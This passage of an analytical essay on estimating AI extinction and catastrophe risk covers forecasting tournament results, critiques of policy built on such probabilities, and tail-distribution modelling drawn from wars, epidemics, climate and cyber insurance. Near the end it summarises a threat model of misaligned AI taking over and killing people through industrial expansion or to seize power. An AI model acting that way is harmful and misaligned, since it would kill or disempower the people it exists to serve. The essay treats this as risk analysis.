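| Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Someone who had trusted the groups equally could use the Olympiad result to weight the experts at about 79% and the superforecasters at 21%, in proportion to the probabilities they gave it (8.6% and 2.3%). Multiplying the odds for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent when they probably share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

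The experts' advantage disappears outside AI. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. Experts may simply expect faster progress in whatever technology they study, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on climate technology.

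Across all the questions with known outcomes, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. (A rule that predicts no change will also be right about human extinction every year until the year it is wrong.)

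Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right people. Medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although they didn't beat trend extrapolation either. This is a good reason to use medians on ordinary questions, but a weaker one for extinction, where the high estimates account for most of the expected deaths and no outcome will ever show whether they were right.

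At least one more recent forecast also looks too slow. In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### From errors about speed to beliefs about severity

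If powerful AI arrives earlier than forecasters expected, more of the century remains in which it could cause a disaster, so the probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 and of extinction should both rise. In written comments, LEAP's participants raised another concern, that fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. But an Olympiad medal doesn't show whether an AI would want to harm people, or whether anyone would survive if it did.

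Among respondents to the tournament's follow-up survey, the experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so differing views about the speed of AI progress explained only part of the disagreement. It would therefore be consistent for superforecasters who now accept that they were wrong about speed to raise their estimates a lot and remain far below the experts.

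Hadshar also reports that, under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median for 2200 rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Part of the remaining gap therefore seems to reflect disagreement about how soon extinction would follow the arrival of such AI. The survey didn't repeat the tournament's definition of extinction, so small differences between these numbers may not mean much.

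The journal article on the tournament gives a reason to be cautious about trusting the experts' long-run forecasts because of their short-run ones. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This could be because people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer risk an embarrassing result, or because the danger really does lie further ahead.

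### The argument that the probabilities are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI, though they don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. They argue from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must therefore be able to explain the probability behind its decision.

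One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the result by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar events to count. Researchers have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

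A good theory can make up for missing historical data. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between an asteroid's size and its frequency. In effect, they have an exceedance curve with plenty of data at the mild end, while the AI curve rests on a couple of judgments near its severe end. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the main unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it.

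Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. The upper quartile of the AI experts' forecasts was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation about what an AI might do, with no quantitative models of how it would lead to disaster.

A forecaster could still earn trust through a good record, as election forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scores hardly penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly.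 Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, their average scores differ by something on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Distinguishing a difference that small from luck would take about a hundred million forecasts.

That number applies only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both scores in nearly the same way and mostly cancels out. About 100,000 events would then be enough, or about 1,000 if all of them had true probabilities below 1%. A tournament on that scale would be expensive but possible. It would show who exaggerates the probabilities of rare events in general, but not whether the same people exaggerate the danger from AI.

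An unnoticed floor like G's would also distort the extinction ratio. If the true probabilities are 1.5% for a catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction, the ratio is about 7%. G would answer 1.5% and 1%, giving a ratio of 67%.

Combining forecasts doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that bias to be upward. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers zero for an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters may choose the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons for underestimation because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

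Their last premise is that, with billions of lives at risk, a cost-benefit analysis that uses a 1% probability of catastrophe can justify stopping AI development, while one that uses 0.01% may not. If nobody can tell which number is closer to the truth, the analysis only makes a guess look rigorous.

### Why a decision still needs a number

A government's decision about a safety measure implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if its documents never state one. Suppose a measure would cost $1,000 per person and halve everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, the measure is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were lower. Calculating this break-even point also makes the task easier, since officials need to judge only whether the risk is above or below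 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that such policies should also do well if the risk is high. The reader added that uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That claim has no reference class either.

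If economists need a number, the tournament's forecasts are a reasonable default. Matt Clancy, for example, used them as inputs for a model of the benefits and dangers of science. Jones made up his yearly risks, and an economist's private guess would have the same weaknesses as the forecasts without the months of argument behind them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, and praise its transparency about methods and reasons. Publishing the forecasts also lets other people replace a number they reject and see how the results change.

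The incentives give less reason to trust these forecasts than they may appear to. Rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers encourages accuracy only if careful thought brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that the medians are public, future participants can simply start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust a little. The resulting agreement would look like progress even if the forecasts were no more accurate.

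Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast less accurately. The institute later found that the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters and using only their lower numbers.

Another commenter on the essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. A government evaluating a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, but a forecast of what will happen already includes the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. An economist who treats the experts' 12% as the risk without any safety measures, and then subtracts the effect of measures the experts had already assumed, counts those measures twice.

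## Choosing a tail shape between and beyond the thresholds

An economist who has chosen probabilities for catastrophe and extinction still has to decide how deadly catastrophes short of extinction are. The AI experts' medians for 2100, S(0.1) = 12% for catastrophe and S(1) = 3% for extinction, are enough to show how much the choice of curve matters if we leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

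### Limits that hold for any shape

Expected mortality is the area under the exceedance curve, and the two forecasts are consistent with any value from 3.9% to just under 12%. The example ignores disasters with a severity below 0.1, so the curve is flat at 12% up to that point, which contributes 0.1 × 12% = 1.2 percentage points. Beyond 0.1, the curve can drop to 3% immediately, which adds 0.9 × 3% = 2.7 points, or stay at 12% until just before extinction, which adds almost 0.9 × 12% = 10.8 points.

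### Three ways to spread the missing 9%

A power law is the usual choice for disasters, because many kinds of losses seem to follow one over at least part of their range. Multiplying the severity by ten always divides the exceedance probability by the same factor, which here has to be 12/3 = 4. The tail exponent α is the power of ten that gives this factor:

10^α = 4, so α = log10(4) = 0.60.

The curve is then S(x) = 0.03 × x^(−0.60), which equals 3% at x = 1 and 12% at x = 0.1. Its area between those two points is

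0.03 × (1 − 0.1^0.40) / 0.40 = 0.03 × (1 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 4.5 points.

Adding the 1.2 points from the flat stretch gives an expected mortality of 5.7%. Extinction accounts for 3 of those points and partial catastrophes for the other 2.7, so the average partial catastrophe kills 2.7/9 = 30% of humanity.

Another option is to spread the 9% evenly on a log scale, which gives 2.7 points of probability to each doubling of the death toll (10% to 20%, 20% to 40% and 40% to 80%). The average loss is then (1 − 0.1)/ln(10) = 39%, and expected mortality is 3% + 9% × 0.39 = 6.5%. The power law gives a lower expected mortality because it puts more probability on small partial catastrophes, with 4.1 points between 10% and 20% and only 1.8 between 40% and 80%.

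Spreading the 9% evenly on a linear scale makes a loss between 10% and 20% as likely as one between 80% and 90%. The average loss is then the midpoint, 55%, so expected mortality is 3% + 9% × 0.55 = 8.0%.

None of these shapes is based on a theory of AI. The even spreads disagree with each other, though each looks neutral, because "evenly" depends on the scale. The log scale will seem natural to someone who thinks about how many times deadlier one disaster is than another, while someone who counts deaths will prefer the plain scale.

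### The effect of the ratio compared with the effect of the shape

The extinction ratio of 25% is uncertain, as other groups' forecasts imply ratios from 1% to 100%. The next table shows expected mortality for four ratios, with the probability of a catastrophe kept at 12%. For the power law, α is 2 at a ratio of 1% and 0 at a ratio of 100%, where the curve is flat.

| Extinction ratio | Lowest possible | Power law | Even on a log scale | Even on a plain scale |
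|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The highest possible value is 12%, or just under it, in every row. In the 25% row, expected mortality differs by a factor of 1.4 across the three shapes. Raising the ratio from 7% to 25% has about as much effect, changing the power-law result by a factor of 1.6. Over the whole power-law column, the ratio changes expected mortality by a factor of five, but that depends on including a ratio of 100%, which comes only from the informal 2008 survey.

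The shape matters most when the ratio is low. At 1%, nearly all catastrophes leave survivors, so expected mortality depends almost entirely on how many people those catastrophes kill. The three shapes then give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly three. At 100%, no catastrophe leaves survivors, so the shape has no effect.

A power law also exaggerates the ratio's effect, because the ratio sets α, which determines how deadly the partial catastrophes are. When the ratio falls from 25% to 1%, the average partial loss falls from 30% to 18%, although no forecaster said anything about partial losses. If that average had stayed at 30%, expected mortality would have fallen to 3.7% instead of 2.3%.

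The probability of extinction depends only on the ratio, rising from 0.12% in the top row to 12% in the bottom row for every tail shape. An economist who cares mostly about future generations can therefore worry less about the shape of the curve between the thresholds.

### Why extinction needs a point mass

The power law in the example continues past a severity of 1. It gives a 2% probability to losses of more than twice the world's population, and half of the 3% it gives to extinction is for losses of more than three times the world's population. The calculation implicitly moved all this impossible probability back to exactly 1, which created a point mass (probability concentrated at a single value) at the death of everyone.

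A smooth curve that ends at 1 is hard to fit because extinction, defined as no more than 5,000 survivors, covers less than a millionth of the severity scale. The curve would have to assign a probability of 3% to that range and only 9% to everything between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. The average probability per unit of severity would then be about 480,000 times as high in the extinction range as in the range below it.

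Ordinary curves don't do this. Suppose the economist keeps α at 0.60, cuts the power law off at 1 and scales up the rest so that S(0.1) is still 12%. The probability of leaving fewer than 5,000 people is then about 1 in 66 million. The curve still looks reasonable on a graph, but it no longer matches the extinction forecast.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes three ways to give a power law an upper limit. The first is this kind of hard truncation, which spreads the probability beyond the limit over all the smaller losses. The second puts that probability at the limit itself, as traders do in some models of derivatives. The third, which Taleb and Cirillo prefer, stretches the scale so that the limit moves out to infinity. They object that truncation creates a "cliff", an abrupt end to the curve that makes measures of risk unstable.

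A point mass treats extinction as a separate kind of event with its own probability. This is easier to defend for extinction than for most financial losses, because in some scenarios, such as an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere, there is little room between a mild disaster and a total one. But a point mass doesn't account for catastrophes that kill nearly everyone. Combining it with a power law leaves only 0.2 percentage points of probability between a 90% loss and extinction.

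### Counting survivors on a log scale

The alternative to a point mass is to measure survivors on a log scale instead of the fraction of people killed. Each tenfold drop in survivors is then one step, so going from eight billion people to 800 million is the same distance as going from 800 million to 80 million, and 5,000 survivors is a little over six steps down. The narrow range of death fractions just below 1 becomes a range wide enough to spread a 3% probability across.

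Taleb and Cirillo's transformation does the same thing. For a loss Y with a lower limit L and an upper limit H, they define

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

If Y is the share of humanity killed, then H = 1, and setting L to zero reduces this to Z = −ln(1 − Y), the negative log of the surviving share. For small losses Z is nearly equal to Y, so a 10% loss becomes 0.105. But a 50% loss becomes 0.69, a 90% loss becomes 2.3, and a loss that leaves 5,000 survivors becomes 14.3. Z has no upper limit, so an economist can fit an ordinary unbounded curve to it, then convert the results back into deaths.

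One candidate is a power law in Z. Extinction is 14.3/0.105, or about 136, times as far along the Z scale as a 10% loss, compared with ten times when measured in deaths. The probability still has to fall by a factor of four over that distance, so α = log(4)/log(136) = 0.28. Converted back into deaths, this gives an expected mortality of 7.6%. A simpler candidate reduces the exceedance probability by the same proportion for each tenfold drop in the number of survivors. That proportion has to be a fifth to produce the same fourfold fall, and the expected mortality is then 11.0%.

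| Curve through 12% and 3% | S(0.5) | S(0.9) | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in deaths, with a point mass | 4.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Even on a log scale of deaths, with a point mass | 5.7% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| Even on a plain scale of deaths, with a point mass | 8.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Power law on the survivor scale | 7.0% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Equal proportional fall for each tenfold drop in survivors | 11.3% | 9.7% | 11.0% |

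The smooth curve in the last row falls so steadily that, to reach 3% at 5,000 survivors, it has to put the chance of losing at least 90% of humanity at 9.7%. Under that curve, most AI catastrophes kill almost everyone. The power law on the survivor scale avoids this by falling quickly at first and then flattening out. But 2.6 of the 3 percentage points it assigns to extinction lie below one survivor, so it still has something close to a point mass.

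The latest Metaculus forecasts give a rough check on the top of the curve. They imply a 9% chance of losing at least a tenth of the population, 2.6% for at least 95%, and 2% for extinction. A power law in deaths fitted to the first and last of these predicts 2.1% for a 95% loss, and a power law on the survivor scale predicts 3.2%. The forecast of 2.6% is about halfway between them. This suggests that forecasters put more probability on near-total losses than a power law in deaths with a point mass at extinction would give, but the evidence isn't conclusive because different people answered the three questions.

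### Wars and epidemics as models for the tail

Cirillo and Taleb developed their method for wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and rescaled the death tolls to the present world population. They estimated a tail exponent, α, of about 0.63. An unbounded power law with α below 1 has no finite average, because ever larger losses keep raising the average. No war can kill more people than exist, so the real average must be finite, and its value depends largely on that upper limit.

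A study of war deaths transformed its data to remove the upper limit on deaths, fitted a curve to the result and converted the curve back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths in present-day terms, it estimated an average of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the 17.7 million average of the recorded wars. The recorded average is too low because the worst wars the curve allows have not happened. The largest recorded war by share of the world's population killed 19% of it. Raising the assumed population from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the estimate only to 40.4 million.

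The average stays fairly stable however the economist treats the upper limit, but the implied extinction ratio, the share of wars killing at least a tenth of humanity that would kill everyone, does not. With α = 0.63 and a point mass, the ratio is 10^(−0.63), or about 23%. On the transformed scale, extinction is about 135 times as far along as a 10% loss, so the same exponent gives about 5%. Cirillo and Taleb don't calculate this ratio, and no record of past wars could confirm either number.

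The exponent of 0.63 for wars is close to the 0.60 in the AI example. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates a similar α, about 0.62, from 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. This agreement does not support the AI forecasts. The AI exponent comes from two medians, and the superforecasters' medians give 0.75. The epidemic estimate is also uncertain, since α ranges from 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error. With a point mass, those two values imply extinction ratios of 34% and 12%.

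Even the claim that epidemics follow a power law is open to doubt. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted a lognormal distribution to the same 72 epidemics. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the average death toll is finite even without an upper limit. Corral then simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted distribution and ran Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostic tests on them. The simulated epidemics looked like the real ones on these tests, although they didn't come from a power law.

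Corral also found that the power-law exponent is 0.344 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths and rises as that cutoff rises, as it would if death tolls followed a lognormal distribution. A statistical test favours the lognormal over the power law unless the analyst keeps only the 21 largest epidemics.

Corral doesn't extend the curves to extinction. If we do, and count every loss above the world's population as extinction, the power law with α = 0.344 gives an extinction ratio of 45% and the lognormal gives 11%. Both curves fit the recorded epidemics reasonably well. Since 72 epidemics over more than two thousand years aren't enough to choose between them, an economist should not expect two forecasts to be enough.

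### Extrapolating from small AI disasters

Forecasters may find smaller disasters easier to judge, so one could fit a curve to their probabilities for those and extrapolate to extinction. The experts in the 2026 LEAP survey gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave a 5% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then.

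The second death toll is 16 million times the first, so the exponent of a power law through the two forecasts is

α = log(62/5) / log(16,000,000) = 1.09/7.20 = 0.15.

On this very flat curve, a disaster ten times as deadly is only about 30% less likely, so the predicted extinction ratio is 10^(−0.15), or about 70%. The tournament's medians for 2050 give ratios of 22% for AI experts and 4% for superforecasters.

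The inputs don't belong on one curve, because the 5% assumes rapid AI progress and the 62% makes no assumption about progress. LEAP's experts gave 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 without that assumption, and using it raises α to 0.21 and lowers the predicted ratio to 62%. The 62% forecast also includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody. If only a tenth of the qualifying events killed 50 people, the first point on the curve would be 6.2%. With this change as well, the line would be flatter and the predicted ratio would rise to 85%, so correcting the mismatches doesn't fix the result.

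Another, smaller problem is that a 62% chance of at least one event by 2050 allows for several events, while a power law describes how the sizes of individual events compare. If events occur independently at a steady rate, 62% corresponds to an average of 0.97 events and 5% to an average of 0.05. Using these averages with the original forecasts gives a ratio of 67% instead of 70%.

The more basic fault is assuming that a single curve covers everything from 50 deaths to eight billion. The causes of small events that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected most often were infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. An economist can learn little from how often those happen about whether an AI would try to kill everyone or be able to do it.

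The AI experts' power law also fails when extended to smaller disasters. It gives a 12% probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the probability quadruples with every tenfold reduction in severity. That makes it 48% at 1% of humanity and an impossible 192% at 0.1%. The curve reaches 100% at about 24 million deaths, which would make it certain that AI kills at least that many people. A power law fitted to the two thresholds may work between them, but an economist who needs probabilities for smaller disasters has to find separate forecasts.

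### Small cyber events and imagined AI disasters

Insurers have better grounds to extrapolate when small events resemble large ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, wanted to know how often a cyber incident would cause losses of $100 billion or more. A recent list contained only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, too few to test a curve. So they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller incidents that had also hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150.

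The claims didn't record total economic losses, so Henderson and colleagues ranked the incidents by number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four known catastrophes from the period were among the ten largest incidents, which suggests that the number of victims is a fair stand-in for losses. A power law with an exponent between 0.70 and 0.85 was statistically plausible, meaning that each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely. The researchers estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest from those years would happen about once every 206 years and cost between $100 billion and $250 billion.

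This extrapolation extends two factors of ten beyond the data, where the difference between five and seven already changes the frequency by a factor of two. The AI calculation spans more than seven factors of ten between its two points and has no recorded events. Henderson and colleagues also counted the same kind of event, in the same way, at both ends of the curve.

Claims data for AI are unlikely to provide a similar foundation soon. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so statistical models built on past losses always lag behind. The worst incidents have also become more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A tail fitted to those years would describe systems that companies have already replaced. And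 because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, one fault could cause losses in many places at once, a risk that wouldn't show up in a record of separate small incidents.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the distribution from imagined disasters instead. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. For a terrorism insurance programme, it described a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specified the street corner, wind speed and wind direction, and asked insurers what they would have to pay.

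Carpenter and colleagues model the total loss as a random number of events, each with a random size. AI forecasts lack the distribution of sizes. Carpenter and colleagues point out that nobody can specify it without some idea of what could go wrong, and they warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. Their proposal has not yet produced a distribution of losses from AI. For the example here, the underwriters would have to say how many people each scenario kills. The missing 9% would then follow from their answers instead of from a formula, but it would still depend on which scenarios the writers thought of.

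### A survey with five thresholds

The closest precedent for fitting curves to experts' probabilities comes from climate economics. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) wanted to estimate the damage from carbon emissions without relying on the usual computer models, which provide little information about extreme outcomes. Pindyck searched for highly cited publications on climate change and emailed 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 responded, and 534 responses remained after Pindyck removed incomplete, incoherent and extreme ones.

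Each expert gave the probability that, without further action, climate change would reduce world GDP in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. These are five points on an exceedance curve, compared with two in the AI tournament. Pindyck converted the losses with the formula −ln(1 − z), where z is the share of GDP lost. This is Taleb and Cirillo's transformation with the lower limit at zero, and it let Pindyck fit unbounded curves to a loss that can't exceed 100%.

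Pindyck tried four families of curves. The gamma distribution has a thin tail, the Fréchet has a fat one, and the lognormal is in between. The fourth, a generalised Pareto, fitted much worse than the others, and Pindyck dropped it. The table shows results for all 534 experts together. R² is the share of the variation in their answers that the curve accounts for. The last column is the estimated damage per tonne of carbon dioxide.

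| Distribution | R² | Expected GDP loss | Expected loss if policy rules out losses of 20% or more | Damage per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.37 | 13.9% | 6.9% | $209 |
| Lognormal | 0.38 | 15.9% | 6.6% | $278 |
| Fréchet | 0.38 | 16.0% | 6.1% | $295 |

The three curves fit about equally well, so we can't tell from the answers whether the tail is thin or fat. The low R² values mostly reflect disagreement between experts. When Pindyck fitted a curve to one person's answers at a time, R² was nearly always above 0.90, but it would be hard to get a low R² when fitting two parameters to six points (the sixth is a probability of 1 that the loss is zero or more).

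Expected losses under the gamma and Fréchet distributions differ by only 15%, but damage per tonne differs by 41%. Pindyck calculates the damage from the benefit of a policy that prevents losses of 20% or more. That benefit is the difference between the two columns of expected losses, which is 7.0 points for the gamma distribution and 9.9 for the Fréchet. Similarly, the choice of shape should matter more for the benefit of a policy against only the worst AI disasters than for the overall expected loss.

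The choice of experts mattered even more. Among those who were fairly confident in their probabilities, the three curves gave $108 to $138 per tonne, about half the figures for the whole group. When Pindyck also removed more of the extreme answers, the range fell to $67 to $86. The confident experts gave about the same most likely loss as the others but usually gave lower probabilities for extreme losses.

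Pindyck's survey can't show how much the shape would matter for AI. Its largest threshold is a 50% loss, and Pindyck's calculations ignore losses above 99%, so the survey has no equivalent of extinction and no need for a point mass. The three curves also had to pass near five points, whereas the AI example has only two, and the curves in the survivor-scale table give results that differ by a factor of almost two.

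### Questions that would narrow the shape

An economist can calculate in advance how much adding thresholds would reduce the uncertainty. With thresholds at 10% and 100%, the gap between the lowest and highest possible expected mortality is 0.9 × 9% = 8.1 points. Also asking about a loss of 55% would cut the gap to 4.05 points whatever the answer, because 55% is halfway between the existing thresholds. Asking about 40% and 70% instead would cut it to 2.7 points.

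A threshold of 50% is easier to explain and works almost as well. If the experts gave a 6% probability to AI killing at least half of humanity, expected mortality would have to be between 5.1% and 9.0%. That range would rule out the steadily falling curve on the survivor scale, which gives 11.0%.

Equally spaced thresholds are best for estimating expected mortality, but someone who wants to know whether civilisation could recover needs more detail at the top of the scale, where "99% killed" still means 80 million survivors. Asking forecasters for the probability that fewer than 100 million, one million or 5,000 people survive would be clearer there. Their answers would also show directly whether they see extinction as a separate kind of event or as the end of a continuous range. If they give nearly the same probability for one million as for 5,000, a point mass at extinction is a good description.

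More questions mean more chances for inconsistent answers. Some of Pindyck's experts gave higher probabilities to larger losses, which is impossible for exceedance probabilities. When an expert's numbers added up to less than 1, Pindyck assumed the expert had given a probability for each range of losses and added them up to get the curve. He excluded the other inconsistent answers.

Researchers could also ask forecasters for the average loss instead of choosing a curve. Ryan Greenblatt gives such an estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die if misaligned AI takes over. The estimate combines a 25% chance of extinction with an average loss of about 35% in the other 75% of takeovers: 25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

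Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die: the AIs' industrial expansion destroys what people need to live, killing people helps the AIs to take over or stay in power, or the AIs actively want people dead. Industrial expansion contributes the most to the risk, as AIs that didn't care about humans could boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. Greenblatt gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs would eventually control, so even a slight wish to do so could be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight wish at 85%. A commenter who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which on Greenblatt's reasoning would make extinction the likely result of a takeover.

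Greenblatt's 35% is an average over all takeovers that leave survivors, including any that kill less than a tenth of humanity. The worked example excludes those, so its average partial loss could be higher. Using 35% would give an expected mortality of 3% + 9% × 0.35 = 6.2%, between the results for the power law and the even spread on a log scale. But if half of the takeovers that leave survivors killed almost nobody, the other half would have to kill 70% of humanity on average, and expected mortality would be 9.3%. The extinction ratio would also change, from 25% of all takeovers to 40% of those that count as catastrophes.

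Greenblatt's definitions also differ from the tournament's. Extinction counts if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and "death" includes rewiring people's brains without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else. The estimate leaves out wars, pandemics and accidents in which AI never takes over.

A survey could avoid these mismatches by asking what share of humanity would die, on average, if AI killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 but left at least 5,000 people alive. Each increase of ten percentage points in the answer would raise the estimate of expected mortality by 0.9 points. The question would have to explain what an average is, because many people would probably give a typical loss instead. If the power law were right, partial catastrophes would kill 30% of humanity on average, but half of them would kill less than 22%. Answering 22% instead of 30%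 would lower the estimate of expected mortality from 5.7% to 5.0%.

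## A worked precedent: Clancy's model of science and engineered pandemics

The 2022 tournament collected forecasts for three thresholds of harm from genetically engineered pathogens: the death of more than 1% of humanity, the death of more than 10%, and extinction. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses these forecasts in a growth model. An economist working on AI would face most of the same choices, and the third threshold lets us test the single power law.

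Clancy asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Science raises incomes and lengthens lives, but it may also help terrorists or governments to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy's report covers pathogens but leaves out AI, because academic institutions still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences, while large companies drive progress in AI. A policy that speeds up academic science would therefore affect AI much less.

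### What a year of science is worth

The model compares the world on its present course with one in which science stops for a year. The pause permanently lowers incomes by 0.25% and slows the fall in death rates, but only after about 74 years, because a discovery takes roughly 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. In return, the pause delays by one year the start of what Clancy calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer pandemic viruses.

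A simplified example shows how large the danger must be to justify a pause. A parent cares about a child and a future grandchild, and d is the extra yearly chance of dying during the time of perils. One more year of danger adds d to the child's chance of dying, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The year of science improves the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The 0.25% rise in income counts as 0.125% because Clancy values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year. The loss equals the gain when 2d = 0.386%, so d is about 0.19%.

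The full model gives a break-even value of 0.15%. In a second version, the number of births stays constant and health gains slow over time. This version gives 0.13%, and Clancy prefers it for estimating the value of science. Both versions discount the future by 2% a year to allow for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply.

### The pathogen forecasts

The table shows the medians that Clancy uses for engineered pathogens by 2100.

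| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity killed | 4% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% killed | 0.85% | 4% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Extinction ratio** | **1.2%** | **25%** |

The biosecurity experts' ratio is the same as the AI experts' ratio for AI. The superforecasters' ratio is far below the 18% they gave for AI.

Of the three forecasts, only the one for the 1% threshold came from the main tournament, where participants debated the question and wrote down their reasons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers didn't want a similar discussion of catastrophe and extinction because it might generate dangerous ideas. They asked about those in short surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the final survey, along with 73 superforecasters.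 Williams also reports slightly different medians for the 10% threshold, 0.8% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

The organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts are probably more worried than most people in their field. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, both for attacks by governments and for attacks by other groups. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by the same date. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes to disaster, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

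### From forecasts to yearly deaths

Clancy first adjusts for the possibility that something else transforms the world before 2100. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 might give a pandemic a low probability only because she thinks the danger will be over by then. For superforecasters, the chance of such a transformation is 3.65%, the sum of a 0.9% chance of extinction from other causes and a 2.75% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in at least one year. For experts it is 30.1%, mostly because AI specialists put the chance of such growth at 25%.

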